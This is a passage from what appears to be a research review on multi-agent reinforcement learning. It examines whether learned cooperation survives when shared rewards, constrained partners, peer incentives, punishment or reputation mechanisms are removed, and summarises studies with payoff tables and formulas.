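
The reason is that an agent's own contribution is hard to detect in a large team's average. Suppose an action raises an agent's own reward by d. In a team of n, it raises the team's average by d/n. If the teammates' rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, they add noise of σ√(n − 1)/n to that average. The effect of the action relative to the noise is therefore

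d / [σ√(n − 1)]

The number of observations an agent needs to detect the effect grows in proportion to its number of teammates, so an agent in a team of 30 needs about 29 times as many as an agent in a team of two. Radke and colleagues prove a related result for the limit of very large teams, where the team reward carries no information about any one member's actions.

Sharing rewards still helps when useful work earns nothing by itself. In a game with four locations, one location paid a reward only after an agent had visited another, unrewarded location. A single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward. In a team of two, an agent that visited the unrewarded location could receive part of its teammate's reward, and the pair earned 66.5%. Adding more agents gave progressively smaller gains.

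The pattern was similar in Cleanup. Teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half gathering apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river. All agents in these tests belonged to one team, so larger teams also meant more agents on the map.

The 2022 experiment avoided this problem by always using six agents. When all six shared one reward, four usually cleaned and only two gathered. Usually only two cleaned and four gathered when the agents were split into two teams of three or three teams of two, and the population earned more. Splitting them into pairs also allowed one kind of free riding, in which both members of one pair typically gathered apples while the other two pairs kept the river clean.

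In a typical run with six agents trained on individual reward from the start, one agent cleaned, the other five relied on its work, and few apples grew. A group that had learned to clean under a team reward might slowly drift towards the same result if its rewards became individual.

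## What happens when partners are no longer constrained?

Constraining a partner, for example by fixing its strategy, does not change the reward function but can change the incentive to cooperate, because an agent earns less from defecting when its partner punishes defection than when its partner ignores it.

Hardly any experiment has taken agents that had learned to cooperate, removed a constraint on their partners, and let the agents keep learning. Most researchers have compared separate training runs with and without the constraint. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) replaced a frozen partner with a learning one partway through training, but their agents had not been cooperating before the switch. Baker changed the partners of cooperative agents, but only after freezing the agents.

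### Partners with a fixed strategy

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner may follow one rule throughout training. The table gives a learner's discounted return against two such partners, both of which begin by cooperating. The payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Learner's behaviour | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 |
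| Alternates, defecting first | 21 | 35 |
| Always defects | 13 | 40 |

Against tit-for-tat, a learner that defects once gains 1 immediately but loses 3 in the next round, when it has to cooperate with a defecting partner to restore cooperation. Defecting therefore doesn't increase its total discounted reward if the discount factor is at least one third. Against an unconditional cooperator, each defection gains 1 with no later loss.

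These incentives explain the earlier results of Babes and colleagues, in which unconditional cooperators earned only about 0.1 per round against a Q-learner, while tit-for-tat players earned about 2.93. If a designer replaced a tit-for-tat partner with an unconditional cooperator, a learner that kept exploring should learn to defect. This might take a while, because the two partners behave identically as long as the learner cooperates.

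Training against tit-for-tat also prepares a learner badly for partners that learn. Babes and colleagues note that the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate whatever happened in the previous round, even if the partner defected, because a tit-for-tat player returns to cooperation as soon as the learner does. A learner that has fully mastered this response cooperates unconditionally, so a new partner that learns could exploit it until the first learner also learned to defect.

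The same could happen if the tit-for-tat player began to learn from individual reward. It could earn 4 per round instead of 3 by defecting against an agent that always cooperates. Babes and colleagues tested neither change. Two plain Q-learners that started from scratch often learned to cooperate, so letting the partner learn wouldn't necessarily lead to permanent defection.

### Tit-for-tat with neural networks

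In a game of many moves, an agent can't simply copy its partner's last action, because no single action counts as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, solved this by training two policies for each agent, a selfish one from its individual reward and a cooperative one from the sum of both players' rewards.

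During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner gains by departing from it. Whenever the partner makes an unexpected move, the agent simulates the game many times from that move and many times from the expected one, then adds the difference in the partner's average reward to the total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k steps, choosing k so that the partner loses more than it gained. The agent then returns to cooperation.

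In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defection adds 1 to the account, and each step of mutual defection lowers the partner's payoff by 2. One step of punishment is therefore enough if the discount factor is above one half. The agent goes back to cooperating after the punishment even if the partner defected throughout, so the rule is more like Pavlov than ordinary tit-for-tat.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins, on a 25-square grid, and in a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2. The table shows how well each policy did when paired with a copy of itself, and how much more a partner earned by cooperating with it than by defecting.

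| Policy | Coins: reward with a copy | Coins: partner's gain from cooperating | Pong: reward with a copy | Pong: partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −41 | −1 | −14 |
| Selfish | 2 | −58 | −7 | −19 |
| Switching between the two | 63 | 33 | −2 | 2.5 |

The cooperative agent, trained on a shared reward, did very well with a copy of itself but gave its partner a strong incentive to defect. The switching agent earned almost as much with a copy of itself and made cooperation the better choice for its partner. It also lost much less to a selfish partner. In Coins, it earned 16 less than a selfish agent would have in its place, while the cooperative agent earned 58 less.

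A simpler rule, under which the agent played the selfish policy forever after any unexpected move, did no better than pure selfishness. Two cooperative networks may choose different moves with the same effect, and this rule counts the difference as defection. The switching agent avoids the problem because it judges moves by how much the partner gains from them.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then fixed one agent's policy in Coins and trained a new agent against it on individual reward. The new agent learned to exploit the cooperative policy but to cooperate with the switching one. This is good evidence that a frozen agent from a shared-reward team can't sustain cooperation by itself when its partner learns. However, the new agent started from scratch rather than from cooperation, so this isn't a full test of removing shared rewards.

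The switching agent still constrains the learner, because it never changes its rule. It also needs a simulator of the game and knowledge of its partner's rewards. The researchers could not repeat the learning test in Pong. Punishment in that game deters only learners that give enough weight to later rewards, and the training algorithm was unstable with such learners.

### Partners that vary

An agent that meets many kinds of partner has to work out how each one behaves. Weis and colleagues trained agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against an agent with a fixed strategy. The fixed agents had randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

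The learning agents came to cooperate with one another under both training methods in the study. They ended in mutual defection when they trained without the fixed partners, or when the researchers told them whom they were facing. These were separate training runs, so they show that varied partners help agents find cooperation, but not whether agents still need those partners afterwards.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps. First, an agent that meets many strangers learns to adapt to each one during the game. Second, adapting leaves it open to extortion. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive one learned to draw it into cooperating while taking the larger share of the reward. Third, when two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

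To test the last stage, the researchers took agents that had learned to extort a frozen partner and trained them against each other. Here a partner constraint did end midway, and cooperation rose. It kept rising with a method in which agents predict how the game will continue, but with a standard policy-gradient method with a critic, it later collapsed into mutual defection in some runs. Ending a constraint can therefore start cooperation, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether existing cooperation would survive, because the agents had been exploiting partners that gave in.

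Baker's agents met varied partners in training because the amount of reward sharing changed at random and each agent had only a noisy reading of it. They reciprocated even when tested on purely selfish rewards. Further experiments show which parts of the training mattered.

Whether the agents learned to cooperate depended partly on how their information differed. When both received the same noisy reading, they learned to defect. When their readings differed but were equally unreliable, they learned to cooperate, but often did so even with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity was strongest when the readings also differed in reliability.

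Reciprocity also became much more stable when Baker gave each agent a 10% chance during training of being replaced by a randomly chosen earlier version of the policy. This is probably because agents that meet only cooperators never use their response to defection, so their rewards don't maintain it. If designers stopped using past versions once agents had learned to cooperate, the agents might continue to cooperate while slowly losing the ability to punish defection. This remains untested, because Baker only compared separate training runs.

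With three players, the agents also learned to judge others by the behavior they had seen. An agent that had only watched the earlier rounds later defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Agents trained on individual reward alone, or without noise, never learned this. In a harder test, an agent first played with a cooperative partner and later had to distinguish it from a defector. In some runs, it cooperated up to 60% more with the familiar partner, but only if it had often trained with past versions.

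In Cleanup and Harvest, Baker's agents also reached high total rewards without shared rewards, whether or not there was noise during training. Baker measured only total reward in these two games, so it is unclear whether the agents had learned to reciprocate or would have kept cooperating with a defector.

### Partners that run the same network

Designers often give all agents one network because it speeds up training. Any change to one agent's policy then changes its partners' policies too. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma must cooperate with the same probability p, each earns 1 + 2p on average, so both do best at p = 1. But ordinary learning rules estimate what each action earns while treating the partner's behaviour as fixed, so greed and fear still favour defection.

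In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents shared one deep Q-network, whose only input was the last actions of the agent and its neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave a reward of 1 and mutual defection gave 0. Greed and fear were always equal, and Weng and Lee varied their shared value, which they call payoff harshness, between 0.1 and 0.4. They also varied how randomly agents acted early in training. After 95,000 steps they turned learning off and measured cooperation for another 5,000, with the same low level of randomness in every test.

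Cooperation fell steadily as either exploration increased or payoffs became harsher. With little exploration, it stayed high even when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. With more exploration, the network's estimated values for cooperating and defecting converged until they were almost equal. The agents' probability of choosing each action depended on the gap between these values. At the test setting, an agent would choose the higher-valued action 73% of the time if the gap were 0.1, and would choose either action with equal probability if the gap were zero. Part of the fall in cooperation may therefore come from near-random choice rather than a learned preference for defection.

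Weng and Lee argue that the neural network could not distinguish lasting cooperation from the temporary effects of exploration. When they added the current level of exploration and the stage of training to its input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Adding only one of the two helped much less reliably. The pattern of connections between agents also mattered, and agents on a network with some long-range links cooperated little at any level of exploration.

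The researchers also divided the agents at random among ten separate networks. Cooperation then partly recovered at high levels of exploration, which they interpret as evidence that sharing one network causes the collapse. But cooperation was much lower overall with ten networks. To locate the collapse, they used a cutoff of 55% cooperation for the single network and 15% for the ten. Because the groups of 90 were random, only about one in ten of an agent's neighbours used the same network, so most of its partners could learn to behave differently from it.

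These were again separate runs. Nobody seems to have taken a cooperative shared network, given each agent its own copy and continued training. The copies would behave identically at first, but each would then learn from its own experience. An agent that began to defect could profit while its neighbours still cooperated, which is harder when agents share a network because every update changes all of them at once. The low cooperation with ten networks fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because those networks had never shared a cooperative policy.

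### Partners who can leave

Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied pairs of agents that learned both whether to cooperate and whether to stay connected. A pair played only if both agents chose to connect, and otherwise both earned 0. Each agent earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and its partner lost 1. In most conditions, the researchers fixed part of one agent's behaviour and let the agents learn the rest. They trained 15 pairs per condition for 200,000 episodes of ten rounds.

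| Locked behaviour of one agent | Nobody can leave | Can leave every second round | Can leave every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | defection | defection | defection |
| Always cooperates | cooperation collapses | cooperation collapses | cooperation recovers after a dip |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperation in most runs | cooperation in most runs, but slower | cooperation, soonest |
| Connects only after the partner cooperates | defection | defection | defection |

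The option to leave mattered most for the unconditional cooperator. It loses 1 per round by staying with a defector and nothing by leaving, so it has a reason to learn ostracism, which means connecting with cooperators and cutting ties with defectors. When it could leave every round, it connected 63.4% of the time after its partner cooperated and 39.9% after its partner defected.

These averages alone would not deter a defector. If the other agent always offered to connect, it would earn more by always defecting (about 0.80 per round) than by always cooperating (0.63). The averages probably combine runs in which the cooperator learned strict ostracism with runs in which it learned hardly any.

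The option to leave supports cooperation only when agents have a good rule for using it. When Ueshima and colleagues stopped agents from learning whom to connect with, the agents connected at random and almost never cooperated. A fixed rule of ostracism also failed if the agent using it was free to defect. Mutual defection gives the same reward as having no connection, so a defector loses nothing when another defector leaves.

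The researchers never removed the option to leave from a pair that had learned to cooperate, but the table suggests what would happen if they did. An unconditional cooperator that could no longer leave would be in the first column, where its partner learned to exploit it. Cooperation with a tit-for-tat player should usually last, because that player can retaliate instead of leaving. If the researchers instead unlocked the cooperative agent, the pair would be in the same situation as those in the first row but would start from cooperation, so it might not end up defecting as they did.

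Russell and colleagues analyse leaving in large populations. In their model, two agents stay together only if both cooperate, and otherwise the learner draws a new partner at random. Defecting therefore carries a cost only if the new partner is likely to be less cooperative than the old one. With two rounds per episode, the total advantage of cooperating is

b × (variance of cooperation rates in the population) − 2c

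where b is the benefit of a partner's cooperation and c is both greed and fear. If every agent cooperates at the same rate, the variance is zero and leaving gives no incentive to cooperate, however long the episode.

This is a problem for a group that has just lost a shared reward, because its members may all cooperate almost all the time. In the simulations by Russell and colleagues, b was 3 and c was 0.1, so the variance had to exceed 0.067. A population with an average cooperation rate of 95% can't have a variance above 0.0475. In two-round episodes, its cooperation would therefore begin to decline even though agents could leave defectors. The decline might stop partway if some agents became much less cooperative than others, because leaving would then matter more. Longer episodes also strengthen the incentive, provided that the agents differ.

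The simulated populations split into a group that cooperated and a group that defected. When all the agents started with a 50% chance of cooperating, larger learning steps helped a cooperative group form, because chance differences in experience then pushed their cooperation rates further apart. Keeping partners together only if both defected worked about as well as keeping cooperators together, since it left defectors with one another. If the designer replaces either rule with always staying or always switching, the earlier theorem applies and the average updates lead to defection.

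Partner choice also helped in other experiments, but again in separate runs. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Q-learners that saw one another's previous moves before choosing partners learned to cooperate from selfish rewards. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) found small fluctuations in cooperation after episode 750 when agents could punish but not choose partners, and none when they could do both.

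In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng found that agents on a grid learned to prefer cooperative neighbours and formed clusters with them. But the training signal also compared an agent's payoff with what the other action earned across the population, so the result doesn't show that individual reward alone would be enough.

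Baker's agents could also form partnerships when tested without shared rewards. In one game, each of five agents could repeatedly choose a partner. Two agents that chose each other earned 2 each, but an agent whose choice was not returned lost 2 and the agent it had chosen gained 1. Agents trained on individual reward formed no pairs and earned nothing, while Baker's agents formed pairs that usually lasted for the whole episode. In a survival game with enough food for only two of three agents, two often kept the third away from the food. In some conditions, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode.

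## Can agents replace the lost reward with incentives of their own?

When a designer removes the shared reward, agents could start rewarding one another for cooperating. With a peer incentive, one agent rewards or penalizes another for its actions, and the recipient learns from this incentive plus its individual reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, cooperating lowers a player's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If a player transfers 1.5 of its own reward to its partner each time the partner cooperates, the partner has a reason to cooperate, and the player still gains 1.5 when it does. But the partner responds to this incentive only after further learning, so an agent that learns only from immediate results will learn to stop making these transfers.

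### Gifts in Harvest

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave ten agents in Harvest an extra action that split a reward of 1 equally among the other agents within range. In one version, the giver lost 1 each time. In another, each agent had a budget of 40 per episode to give away without losing any reward itself. In a third, this budget started at zero and grew by 1 for every two apples the agent gathered.

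Agents that could not give gifts went through the collapse that Perolat and colleagues had found, from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. So did agents that could give gifts without losing any of their own reward. Agents that lost reward when they gave gifts had only a brief dip, and they reached their best return around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

By the end of training, the agents had almost stopped giving, as in the one-round games of Wang and colleagues. The beam that removes other agents from play kept the apples growing. Lupu and Precup think that gifts that reduced the giver's reward helped partly by accident. Early in training, agents often acted at random, and a random gift reduced the giver's reward by 1 if anyone was in range. Agents therefore learned to use the beam on whoever stood in front of them, and could already aim it well when the apples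 ran short.

The researchers also saved agents at various points in training, disabled both gifts and the beam, and tested the agents without retraining them. Among agents saved between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, those whose gifts had come out of their own reward showed more restraint and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Agents saved later harvested all the apples, whichever gift rule they had trained with. This directly tests the removal of a peer incentive, but gifts were already rare by that stage of training, so the later failure mostly shows how much these groups depended on the beam.

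The agents couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't favour generous partners or refuse selfish ones. Lupu and Precup cite animal research that treats the ability to identify cheats as a condition for lasting generosity.

### Learning what a payment achieves

An ordinary learner judges an action by the rewards that follow in the same episode, while a payment may change the recipient's behaviour only many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, addressed this by giving each agent a second neural network that decides payments. Training repeats four steps:

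1. The agents play an episode, and each agent's payment network sets a reward for every other agent, based on what that agent did.
2. Each recipient updates its policy using its individual reward plus the payments.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment network to increase its own reward from the environment in that new episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first one.

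For the last step, agent i has to work out how its payments changed its own return J through the other agents' learning:

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ/∂ηᵢ) (∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ)

ηᵢ is the parameters of agent i's payment network, and θⱼ is the parameters of agent j's updated policy. The first factor measures how the payments changed agent j's policy, and the second measures how that change affected agent i. The outside planner of Baumann and colleagues used a similar method to raise the group's total reward, whereas each payer here tries to raise only its own reward.

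Pairs of these agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But when one was paired with an ordinary learner, it defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating. Agents can thus use peer incentives to obtain one-sided cooperation as well as to support mutual cooperation.

In the game Escape Room, one of two agents must take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Pairs with payment networks came close to the best possible total of 9. Ordinary learners with an extra "pay" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely across 20 runs. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other gathered almost all the apples and paid it. Together they earned nearly as much as agents trained centrally on the joint reward.

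At the end of training in Escape Room, the agent at the lever was still receiving these incentives, whereas the gifts in Harvest had faded. Without them it would lose 1 each time and get nothing back, so further learning should lead it to stop. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

An incentive network can also get worse once cooperation is established. In tests with scripted partners at 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the apple gatherer in Cleanup rewarded successful cleaning much more than shots that missed the waste. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, perhaps because the partner it trained with had stopped missing and the network no longer had examples of misses to learn from. Baker's agents similarly needed to meet defectors from time to time to keep responding well to them.

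### Everyone prefers that somebody else pays

In a larger group, an agent that pays for incentives benefits everyone, including agents that pay nothing. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a game in which contributing costs a player 1 and adds 3 to a pool that the participants share. With ten participants, a contributor gets back 0.3 from its own contribution, for a net cost of 0.7. A punisher contributes and also pays 0.35 to fine each defector 2.

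One punisher is enough to make contributing the better choice for everybody else. If the punisher gets a defector to contribute, the punisher and the eight other players each gain 0.3 per round, but only the punisher gives up reward to punish. Everyone gains if someone punishes, but each player prefers that another does it, a problem called the second-order social dilemma.

Dong and colleagues calculate how strongly learning favours punishing over contributing without punishing:

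−k × (expected number of defectors among the other players)

where k is the cost of imposing one fine. With two defectors, a punisher earns 0.7 less than a player that only contributes. The size of the fine does not appear in the formula. The same is true in an evolutionary model in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), where the enforcers' disadvantage depends only on what they pay.

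Suppose a group loses its shared reward while everyone is still contributing and some members are ready to punish defectors. While no one defects, being ready to punish doesn't reduce an agent's own reward, but no reward reinforces it either. Once defectors appear, punishing them significantly reduces the punisher's own reward, and agents tend to learn to leave it to others. Rewarding cooperators is even harder to sustain, because the agent giving the rewards has to keep giving up some of its own reward while everyone cooperates.

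One remedy is for punishers to fine contributors that don't punish. Dong and colleagues propose another, based on homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate with each other. In their version, agents that act alike in the game also become more alike in the incentives they give. In the ten-player game, cooperation lasted only with homophily, and only from some starting points near the one where everyone punishes. Homophily favours whichever kind of contributor is more common, so it could also stop punishment from spreading in a group where few agents punish.

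They then let agents in Cleanup and Harvest reward or penalize one another, with the giver losing a tenth of the amount given, and added homophily as an extra term in training. In a five-agent Cleanup, three agents came to gather apples and reward the other two for cleaning. In a three-agent version trained without the extra term, rewards to cleaners rose and fell sharply during training. In groups of five and ten, agents trained without the term did worse than every other method in the comparison. The experiment shows that the term helps a group develop stable incentives, but not whether a group that already has them still needs it, because these agents never trained with it.

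In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) avoid the second-order dilemma by not letting agents choose whether to punish. A network trained on an agent's own rewards identifies actions that harm that agent, and a fixed rule then imposes a fine, which also reduces the punisher's reward. If fines fail to reduce defection, the rule applies them less often.

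In the five-player public goods game, defecting gains a player 0.4, so fines from the four others outweigh this gain if each is above 0.1. The cost of punishing doesn't affect the choice to contribute because an agent bears it either way. In the experiments, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every cost tested, while fines of 0.2 did so only when the cost was fairly low. If agents could decide whether to punish, the cost would matter again and the second-order dilemma would return. Most of the comparison methods gave agents an ordinary "punish" action, and most of those agents never learned to use it effectively.

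### Incentives that adjust to the size of rewards

Incentives of a fixed size can become too weak when the environment's rewards grow, as Altmann and colleagues showed for tokens. Learned payments can have the same problem because the designer sets an upper limit on the payment networks' output. DRIVE, the method Altmann and colleagues propose, has agents exchange differences in reward instead.

After each step, an agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the result. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and a neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent. If a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps exploiting a cooperator, the defector reports 4, the cooperator's average is 0, and the reply is −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with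 4. Greed and fear both become −3, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. If all rewards double, the transfer doubles.

The incentive is much weaker when cooperation is already established, because the reply depends on the partner's average. If a player defects after 99 rounds of mutual cooperation, its partner's average is still 2.97. The reply is −1.03, which leaves the defector with 2.97 instead of 3, a loss of only 0.03 for the first defection. The penalty grows if the exploitation continues.

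Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and a 12-agent Harvest. With ordinary rewards, DRIVE and fixed tokens did about equally well in the larger games. When the size of rewards changed during training, cooperation under DRIVE barely fell, except for short dips when rewards came close to zero. Fixed tokens did worse in most cases, sometimes worse than learning without incentives. Learned incentives still worked in the four-agent Coin Game but not in the other games.

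DRIVE works only if agents follow the protocol. In the researchers' analysis of a two-player game, a defector that doesn't report its reward keeps the full 4. They argue that such an agent also gives up the benefits of the exchange, but two cooperators in this game transfer nothing, so it gives up little. If no agents take part, they all learn from individual reward again. Larger groups can tolerate some agents not reporting, because one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, but only if the defector reports its own reward.

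### Preferences that need no access to others' rewards

Designers can also build concern for others into each agent. This usually requires the agent to see the others' rewards, which may be impossible outside a simulation. Mohamed and colleagues removed this requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then apply the same model to what it sees others doing. An agent that has learned that eating an apple earns a reward of 1 will estimate that another agent also receives 1 for eating an apple. These estimates replace the others' true rewards in a social preference, such as a dislike of unequal returns.

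The researchers compared these agents with agents that saw the true rewards and with independent learners trained by plain PPO. In a five-agent Escape Room, where three agents must pull the lever, the independent learners never did so. The best agents using estimates and the best agents with true rewards both reached the highest possible total, 17.

In Cleanup, two agents did nearly all the cleaning in the most productive group with true rewards. The fairest group using estimates gathered about 12% fewer apples, but its five members shared both the cleaning and the apples about equally. Agents using estimates also counted the rewards they expected others to earn soon, so they did not treat a cleaner as badly off when apples were about to grow. Counting expected rewards caused problems when agents could see only part of the map, and cooperation based on a dislike of inequality collapsed.

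The method did less well in Harvest. The best agents using estimated rewards earned twice as much as plain PPO agents. Those using true rewards earned even more, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

The study shows that agents can do without information about others' rewards. It doesn't show that they can do without the social preference, because the researchers left it on for the rest of training once they had activated it. In Escape Room, the same agents gave up reward in every episode to get the lever pulled, so they would have a clear reason to stop if the preference ended. Mohamed and colleagues tried to spread this loss by giving less weight to the gains of agents that had done well in earlier episodes. The agents then shared the work, but earned only about a quarter of the best total.

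### Reputations that the agents assign

Judging others can be cheaper than paying them. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played social dilemmas with its four neighbours. One network chose whether to cooperate and another rated the neighbours. An agent's reputation P, between 0 and 1, was a running average of its ratings. It learned from the reward

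r × [β + (1 − β)P]

where r is its individual reward and β is the part that doesn't depend on reputation. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting on a cooperator pays 1.3, cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors have a reputation of 0. Among cooperative neighbours, cooperating is then better if β is below 0.77.

Agents lose no reward by rating a neighbour, so they can't gain by leaving the rating to others. But the designer still decides what makes a good rating. Each agent's rating network is trained to influence neighbours in ways that benefit that agent. It is also penalised for disagreeing with other raters, and a moderate penalty worked best.

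The table shows the average rate of cooperation after training. Greed and fear are both 0.1 in the milder Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.3 in the harsher one. In the two Stag Hunts, fear is again 0.1 and 0.3, while greed is -0.1 and -0.3.

| Role of reputation | Prisoner's Dilemma, milder | Prisoner's Dilemma, harsher | Stag Hunt, fear 0.1 | Stag Hunt, fear 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 10% | 28% |
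| Agents see it, but it doesn't affect reward | 95% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| Agents see it, and it affects reward | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The middle row shows that reputation can support cooperation purely as information, because agents can treat neighbours differently according to their ratings. In the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, information alone was not enough. Even with reputation affecting reward, when Ren and colleagues made defection slightly more tempting, agents found it harder to recognise cooperators, who eventually disappeared.

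Agents also have to agree on what a good reputation means. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an extra reward based on how an agent would fare against itself increased cooperation but did not solve this problem.

### What the designer still supplies

None of these studies took a cooperative group, removed what the designer had built in, and let the agents keep learning from individual reward.

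| Method | What the designer builds in | Closest test of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts in Harvest | an extra action and a rule for who bears the cost | frozen agents without gifts or the beam stripped the map |
| Learned payments | a payment network, a cap on payments and a cost for paying | none |
| Homophily | actions to reward and fine, and a training term that makes similar agents give alike | new agents trained without the term had unstable payments |
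| Automatic punishment | the rule that decides when to punish | none |
| DRIVE | a protocol for exchanging rewards | analysis shows that defecting pays again if agents ignore it |
| Preferences based on estimates | the social preference | new agents trained without it never pulled the lever in Escape Room |
| Learned reputation | the effect of ratings on reward, and the goal of the rating network | new agents trained without the effect on reward failed to cooperate in the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperated in the other games |

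It matters whether the designer gives agents only a way to reward each other or also a reason to do it. If giving reward is an ordinary action and the full amount is deducted from the giver's individual reward, a group that keeps giving has replaced the designer's incentive with its own. When gifts in Harvest were deducted this way, the agents learned to give almost nothing.

The learned incentives are nearly the agents' own, since each agent gives them to raise its own reward. But the penalty for giving them applies only when training the network that chooses the incentives, and is never subtracted from the reward that trains the giver's policy. The incentives therefore add to the total reward that the agents learn from, so they come partly from the designer. Recipients also cannot refuse an incentive.

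A social preference, an automatic fine or a compulsory exchange of rewards gives agents a reason to cooperate that their individual rewards do not. Until someone removes that incentive and continues training, it is best to treat it as another built-in support for cooperation, replacing the team reward.

Learned reputation in the milder Prisoner's Dilemma is probably the best candidate for such a test. Researchers could take the cooperative agents, set β to 1 so that ratings no longer affect reward, and continue training. Agents whose reward never depended on ratings reached 95% cooperation in this version, so cooperation should have a good chance of lasting. In the harsher version, the same change would probably end cooperation.
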